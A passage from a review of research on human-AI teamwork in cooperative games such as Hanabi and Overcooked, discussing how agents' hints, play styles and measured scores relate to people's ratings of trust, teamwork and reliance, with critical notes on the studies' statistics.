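With an AI partner, the gap depended heavily on the agent. Two of the three agents, Full and Intentional, choose each hint to prompt a particular action from the person, while Outer does not. People took similar risks with all three, but failed on 14.4 per cent of plays with Full, 17.6 per cent with Intentional and 34.4 per cent with Outer. The gaps were +24.1, +20.2 and +6.2 points respectively. The agent was drawn at random for each game, and Outer's gap was also lower when Fukushima and colleagues compared the same people's games with different agents.

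People sometimes played cards that no hint had pointed to. These plays failed 22 per cent of the time in human pairs, against a predicted 69 per cent, but 84 per cent of the time with AI partners, against a predicted 72 per cent, possibly because people mistook some of the agent's actions for signals.

Off-Belief Learning offers a useful comparison because its first level learns to read moves almost literally and each later level reads more into them. With copies of the same agent as partners, the gap rose at every level:

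| Level | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

Higher levels of Off-Belief Learning played riskier cards but still failed less often than level 1. Their gaps are close to that of human pairs, but they don't necessarily use human conventions. As described in the section on Off-Belief Learning, higher levels worked better with some outside partners and worse with others.

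A larger gap does not mean better play. Full had a gap of +16.9 points on its own plays and failed 15.4 per cent of the time, while Intentional almost never took a risk and almost never failed. A gap of zero also does not show that a partner's hints carried no extra meaning. When a level 1 agent played with a level 5 partner, its overall gap of +0.1 averaged −19.5 points on cards that no hint had pointed to with small positive gaps on the rest.

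Several differences also confound the comparison between people and agents. The human pairs came from a site whose community publishes a system of conventions, so the gap would probably be smaller for casual players. Two of the 228 people in the games with AI partners made more than half of the human plays, although weighting every person equally lowers the gap only to +14.6 points. The game records also cannot rule out that some human pairs communicated outside the game.

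Finally, the gap does not show how the player was reasoning. A player who interprets a hint as an instruction could produce the same gap as one who always plays the latest hinted card with a partner who has learned to allow for it. Fukushima and colleagues suggest experiments that swap partners to tell such explanations apart.

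## What makes people trust an AI partner

Researchers ask people to rate the agents they have played with, because a team's score does not show whether the human player would want the same partner again. In this research, trust usually means a person's belief that a partner will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. For example, a Hanabi player who trusts a hint plays the card it points to and risks one of the team's three lives.

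Designers should aim for trust that matches what the agent can do, because more trust can make a team play worse. In Hanabi, if an agent hints cards that it wants its partner to discard, a player who trusts it to hint playable cards will keep losing lives.

### Other-Play against a rule-based bot

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 adults play with two agents. One was an Other-Play agent also trained to predict facts about its own cards. Its training method had the best published cross-play score at the time. The other was SmartBot, whose hand-written rules include common human conventions. The researchers expected people to score higher with the Other-Play agent and to like it more.

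Each person played three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which. After every game they used a scale of 1 to 7 to rate 12 statements, such as "The agent and I have good teamwork" and "I do not trust the agent". At the end they answered eight questions comparing the two agents, including which one they preferred, trusted more and understood better.

The scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.709). This gives no reason to think that either agent was the better partner, though it doesn't prove that they were equally good. But people favoured SmartBot by a statistically significant margin on seven of the eight comparison questions, all except the one about which agent caused more mental work.

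Some players preferred SmartBot even though they had done far better with Other-Play. The table gives total points over three games for the three people who reached 24 in a game with Other-Play and for the person with the highest total over all six games.

| Participant | With Other-Play | With SmartBot | Preferred partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 57 | 28 | SmartBot, strongest answer |
| 19 | 68 | 48 | SmartBot, strongest answer |
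| 20 | 70 | 35 | SmartBot, strongest answer |
| 2 | 68 | 54 | SmartBot, second-strongest answer |

Participant 20 averaged 23.3 points per game with Other-Play and 11.7 with SmartBot.

Siu and colleagues compared the 19 people who rated their own experience above 5 out of 7 with the other ten. Both groups gave SmartBot similar ratings, but the experienced players rated Other-Play lower than the others did on all five statements compared, including the one about teamwork. A likely reason is that experts expect hints to follow conventions they know. The researchers also report that experience correlated significantly with the score only in SmartBot's games, but the correlations, 0.25 for SmartBot and 0.19 for Other-Play, are too close to show a difference between the agents.

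The players' comments explain some of the dislike. One complained that the Other-Play agent ignored hints: "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Others stopped trying to coordinate with it, which would also make it less tiring to play with. In MIT's article about the experiment, *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, a researcher describes a participant who found SmartBot "dumb but workable". The article also reports that all 29 people preferred SmartBot, but the study reports only a clear average preference.

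The result for trust depends on how the researchers asked about it. At the end, people said they trusted SmartBot more, but their ratings of the statement "I do not trust the agent" after each game showed no significant effect of either agent or experience. Someone can trust one partner more than another without trusting either very much.

Under the scoring rule, teams kept their points when they ran out of lives, but losing that way probably feels much worse than finishing the deck with the same score. If games with Other-Play ended in a loss more often, players also had a reason to dislike it that the average score doesn't show.

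### Eight agents and 241 people

With only two agents, it is impossible to tell which of their many differences people were reacting to. Siu and colleagues therefore ran a larger experiment for their 2025 paper. They tested eight kinds of agent:

- three bots with hand-written rules: SmartBot, HolmesBot and RandomBot, which picks any legal move;
- Other-Play and Any-Play, both with the card-prediction exercise;
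- Off-Belief Learning (OBL) at levels 1, 2 and 4.

The researchers chose these agents to cover a wide range of scores and playing styles. They analysed data from 241 of the 245 adults who finished the experiment, because a server fault lost the other four people's scores. Each person had to show that they understood the rules, then played four games with one agent and four with another. The choice and order of agents were random, and the players knew them only as the "first bot" and "second bot". The first game with each agent was for practice. Participants earned $5 plus a dollar for every point of their average score in the other games, so they had a financial reason to value a partner that helped them score.

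After each set of four games, participants rated eight statements from 1 to 7. The teamwork rating is the sum of the answers to six of them:

- The bot and I have good teamwork.
- I understand the bot's intentions.
- The bot understands my intentions.
- I trust the bot to do the right thing.
- The bot is predictable.
- The team would perform well in a future game.

(The paper gives the range as 0 to 35, but the total of six answers on a seven-point scale spans 36 points.) Players could also press a button during a game to mark their partner's last move as "questionable". The researchers gave no examples of such moves, to avoid influencing what people objected to.

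People gave RandomBot the lowest ratings and the OBL agents some of the highest. People therefore don't reject agents just because they learned by reinforcement learning. The 2021 experiment had left that possibility open.

Other-Play and Any-Play had the highest inter-algorithm cross-play scores of the eight, but people rated both of them low. Their success with other AI agents did not carry over to human partners, with whom both scored lower than the OBL agents did. The low ratings therefore don't show that people dislike partners who help them score.

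In the later study, SmartBot and Other-Play received similar teamwork ratings. Siu and colleagues describe this as largely in line with the 2021 results, but those results showed a clear preference for SmartBot. Differences in the players' experience may explain the change. About two-thirds of the 2021 group rated their experience above 5 out of 7, while only 93 of the 241 later participants rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or more. The less experienced players in 2021 also rated the two agents similarly.

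### What predicts the ratings

Siu and colleagues then looked for measures of an agent's play that would predict its teamwork rating. Except for the score with people, they calculated all the measures from games between AI agents. Three of them need some explanation:

- Variety of moves is the entropy of an agent's choices among Hanabi's 20 possible moves. A second version uses the 400 possible pairs of a partner's move and the agent's reply.
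- Instantaneous coordination measures how much one player's move reveals about the other player's next move.
- Context independence is high when an action tends to stand for the same fact about the game, whatever the situation.

The table shows each measure's correlation with the teamwork rating, both with and without RandomBot.

| Measure | With RandomBot | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Score with people | 0.35 | 0.20 |
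| Self-play score | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Intra-algorithm cross-play | – | 0.23 |
| Inter-algorithm cross-play | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Variety of moves | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| Variety of move-and-reply pairs | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Instantaneous coordination | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Context independence | −0.03 | −0.22 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Playing a card known to be unplayable | 0.33 | 0.06 |
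| Playing a card known to be playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |

RandomBot changes most of these figures because it scores far lower than the other agents. It averages 1.6 points with agents from other algorithms, while the other seven average between 6.2 and 16.4. People also rate it lowest, so this one agent creates much of the apparent link between cross-play and ratings. Knowing that people dislike a partner who moves at random doesn't help a designer choose between competent agents. Without RandomBot, the correlation between inter-algorithm cross-play and ratings is 0.05 and not significant (p = 0.344).

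According to the abstract of the 2025 paper, an agent's score with a human partner predicts people's preferences less well than several other measures, including the agent's "ability to team with other AI". The figures support this only weakly. With RandomBot included, inter-algorithm cross-play predicts preferences barely better than the human score does (0.37 against 0.35). Without RandomBot, it predicts them much less well (0.05 against 0.20).

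Intra-algorithm cross-play correlates slightly more strongly with ratings than the human score does, at 0.23 against 0.20, but the two figures cover different agents. The 0.23 comes from five learned agents, because rule-based bots have no separate training runs to pair, while the 0.20 also includes SmartBot and HolmesBot. The gap is also smaller than the standard error of each correlation, which is about 0.05 even if every rating is treated as independent. That estimate assumes about 400 ratings without RandomBot, a number inferred from the published p-values. Intra-algorithm cross-play explains only about 5 per cent of the variation in ratings, and the human score about 4 per cent.

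The same abstract lists two other kinds of measure as better predictors than the human score. Variety of moves has a stronger correlation than the human score only when RandomBot is excluded. Two of the three measures of good and bad single moves beat the human score only when RandomBot is included, and the third never does. Only instantaneous coordination and the variety of move-and-reply pairs beat it both with and without RandomBot. The figures for instantaneous coordination come from a curve that rises and then falls, which can fit eight agents more easily than a straight line can. The curve's shape is based on the theory that partners can react to each other too little or too much.

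The comparison is also uneven. The human score comes from each person's own few games, so it depends partly on the luck of the cards, which lowers its correlation with the ratings. The AI-only measures average over many more games.

However, each AI-only measure has one value per agent, so it cannot explain why two people rated the same agent differently. If a quarter of the variation in ratings came from differences between agents and the rest from differences between people and games, no AI-only measure could have a correlation with the ratings above $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$, however well it captured what people like about an agent. This may be part of the reason some of the correlations look weak.

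### Visibly bad moves

Suppose the red stack has reached 2, and an agent knows from hints that one of its cards is the red 3. The agent discards that card, when playing it would certainly have scored a point. The mistake is obvious to its partner, who can see the card and the stack and remembers the hints.

Game theorists call an action dominated if another action does better whatever the other players do. Judging only by the immediate result, Siu and colleagues counted two kinds of dominated action: discarding a card that the agent knows is playable, and playing a card that it knows is unplayable, which loses a life.

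They estimate that the teamwork rating falls by 9 points for every extra percentage point of turns on which an agent discards a card it knows is playable. In games with other agents, however, none of the seven agents besides RandomBot did so on more than 0.5 per cent of its turns, so the 9-point figure assumes that the trend continues to twice their highest rate. The predicted difference between the best and worst of the seven is about 4.5 points. If RandomBot, at 4.1 per cent, is included, the estimated fall is only 2.5 points per percentage point.

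The results for playing unplayable cards are even less stable. With all eight agents, the correlation is 0.33, which would suggest that people prefer partners who waste lives. It drops to 0.06 without RandomBot and to about −0.16 without both RandomBot and HolmesBot. Games with these two bots tend to end so early that the bots seldom learn which of their cards are unplayable, so they rarely make this mistake.

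Siu and colleagues suggest that plays of this kind may help explain the low ratings of Other-Play and Any-Play. In games between agents, Other-Play and Any-Play made such plays on 1.2 per cent of their turns, compared with 1.0 per cent for OBL levels 2 and 4. These figures come from the paper's table, but its text gives a rate below 0.5 per cent for every agent except Other-Play. A difference of one turn in 500 seems too small to explain why people liked OBL so much better. The difference may be larger with human partners, whose hints an agent can misread.

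The button clicks are better evidence because they come from games with people. Of the clicks made after an agent played a card, 43 per cent were for cards it knew were unplayable. Of those made after a discard, 13 per cent were for cards it knew were playable. Both kinds of move are rare, so people evidently notice and object to them. But most clicks were for other moves. Ignoring a hint, for example, can annoy a partner even when it is not a provable mistake. The percentages would be more useful if we also knew how many dominated moves people let pass and how many clicks concerned RandomBot.

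Siu and colleagues propose training agents to avoid moves that look bad to a person, even if those moves would help later, or explaining such moves beforehand. MIT's article compares these to a move the Go program AlphaGo made in 2016, which commentators took for a mistake but later analysis showed to be excellent. AlphaGo did not need its opponent to understand the move. In Hanabi, a partner who thinks an agent has blundered may stop acting on its hints, so a clever move can lower the score if that partner doesn't see the point of it.

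### How far the Hanabi ratings can be trusted

The 2025 experiment has hundreds of ratings but only eight agents, and its main question is about agents. The published significance tests treat each rating as a separate piece of evidence. Ratings from two hundred more people would make each agent's average more precise, but there would still be only eight agents for comparing playing style with ratings.

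If each agent counts as one data point instead, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.75 across seven agents to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and stronger than about 0.88 across the five learned agents used for intra-algorithm cross-play. These thresholds apply to the agents' average ratings, which can correlate much more strongly with a measure than individual ratings do. By that standard, the small published p-values greatly overstate how certain we can be that the same patterns would appear with other agents.

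The agents also differ in many ways at once. OBL's agents read hints more literally than Other-Play's, score higher with people and rarely discard a playable card. Any of these differences could explain why people like them. Many of the measures are so closely correlated that Siu and colleagues could not separate their effects in a single analysis. It would help to test a filter that stops a learned agent from making obvious mistakes, as the 2021 paper suggests. If people rated the same agent with and without the filter, the two versions would differ mainly in their bad moves.

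Each person rated just two agents, so playing with the first could affect their rating of the second. Someone who has just played with RandomBot, for example, may rate the next agent more generously. Random assignment prevents this effect from favouring one agent on average, but the effect still adds noise to the ratings.

Trust is only one of the six items. An agent that scores 7 for predictability and 2 for trust gets the same total as one with those two scores reversed, if the other answers are equal. The correlations above therefore describe people's general opinion of the agent as a teammate, and can't show what makes them trust it.

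### New scales for cooperation

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) introduces two questionnaires that measure some of these opinions separately. People answer both on a scale from 1 to 6.

The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about how a partner behaved during one task, such as "I had the feeling that the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve." The scale draws on a theory of joint activity in which a good partner shows its intentions, behaves predictably, responds to guidance and knows its own limits.

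The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements about whether the two players felt like a team. Three are about the team as a whole, three about the person's own contribution and three about the partner's. The scale builds on theories that cooperating means giving something up to benefit someone else, and that teammates commit to a common goal.

Attig and colleagues tried the scales with 94 students. Each student played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with Piers (a rule-based bot derived from human play), and two with a Rainbow agent that had learned the game by playing with Piers.

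| Average rating (1 to 6) | Human partner | Piers | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Teaming perception, overall | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| – the team as a whole | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| – the person's own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| – the partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |

The students rated Piers almost as highly as a human partner. Piers scored slightly lower on perceived cooperativity, and the overall difference in teaming perception was not significant. Rainbow scored far lower on both scales. The students learned whether their partner was human after playing but before rating it, which could have influenced the comparison between Piers and people. This can't explain the gap between Piers and Rainbow, since the students knew that both were artificial.

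This result does not show that people generally prefer hand-written rules to learned agents. Rainbow had practised only with Piers, and an agent that practises with a single partner usually does badly with others. People liked the learned OBL agents in the 2025 experiment. Attig and colleagues have also not yet compared the ratings with task performance, so students may have rated Rainbow lower mainly because their games with it went badly.

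People rated their own contribution at about 4.6 whichever partner they had. With Rainbow, those who rated themselves higher tended to find the agent less competent (a correlation of −0.36). Attig and colleagues suspect that these self-ratings reflect how cooperative people generally think they are, and they want to revise this part of the scale. Including the self-ratings in the overall score makes a bad partner look better. In the table, Rainbow scores 3.3 overall but only 2.8 for teamwork and 2.4 for its own contribution.

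Neither scale measures trust directly. In two further studies, Attig and colleagues gave a separate trustworthiness questionnaire to 182 people who checked facts with a chatbot and 133 people who used a route planner for electric cars. Trustworthiness ratings correlated with perceived cooperativity at 0.57 to 0.76. People who found a system more cooperative also tended to find it more trustworthy, but they answered both questionnaires in the same sitting, which can inflate such correlations.

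### Ratings outside Hanabi

In Overcooked, scores have matched people's opinions more closely. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent with many partners in many different kitchens. Their method had the highest average intra-algorithm cross-play score of those they compared. They then had 73 people play with this agent and five others, in random order. The new agent scored highest in both kitchens tested, and people rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

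*Controllable Complementarity* (2025) similarly reports that in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, people scored higher with an agent trained with an alternative method than with a self-play agent, and they also preferred it.

The difference between the games may help explain this. An Overcooked partner that blocks a corridor both lowers the score and annoys the other cook, while a Hanabi agent can score well using conventions that baffle its partner. But neither Overcooked result shows that cross-play predicts people's opinions, because the agents people liked more also scored higher with people. To test this, researchers would need agents that score equally well with people but differ in cross-play.

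These studies also measure different opinions. Kang and colleagues asked people to rate a single statement, "The AI partner and I coordinated well as a team". *CooT* (2025) had its participants rank the agents by how well they seemed to cooperate. Neither the rating nor the ranking measures trust, and a ranking can't show whether people found even the best agent acceptable.

Sheng and Paleja asked participants about trust, fluency, satisfaction and how fairly the team shared the work. They adapted some questions from a study of TALENTS, an agent that keeps revising its guess about its partner's strategy during play. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduced TALENTS. Participants generally rated Sheng and Paleja's agent more favourably than the other two, though human teammates remained a strong baseline. These averages are only a rough guide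 because the study had 30 participants spread over two team sizes.

Winning with an AI teammate does not guarantee that people rate it highly. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), people won 13 of 21 games with an AI teammate, lost four and drew four. Their ratings averaged 3 for trust and 2.72 for satisfaction. The paper describes the trust average as a lack of trust, but it calls the same average neutral for a question about how well the teammate's moves matched the person's own. Trust ratings also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.3.

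### Do people keep relying on the agent?

A person can report trusting a partner and still ignore its hints. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, a 2026 experiment, compares reported trust with behaviour in a group game. People who placed more trust in a teammate labelled as an AI contributed more to the group (p = 0.006), but those who were more accepting of AI in general contributed less (p = 0.001). Generous people may be more trusting, so the first result doesn't show that raising someone's trust would make them contribute more.

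Trust may also change as people get to know a partner. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), a hidden person controlled what participants believed was an AI teammate. After the first session, participants rated this teammate as significantly less helpful and a worse leader than participants in all-human teams rated the person in the same role. By the third session the differences were negligible, which the paper interprets as growing trust. Because the "AI" was a person, the result mainly suggests that an initial prejudice can fade when the teammate turns out to be good. An agent that keeps making baffling moves could instead lose people's trust, as happened with the players who gave up on Other-Play.

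Researchers could measure reliance directly by recording how often people act on an agent's suggestions and whether this changes over many games. The Hanabi records that Fukushima and colleagues analysed allow a rough version of this measurement. People took similar risks with the agents Full and Outer, so they apparently did not become more careful with Outer, even though its hints served them worse. They may have had too little time with either agent to learn how far to trust it.
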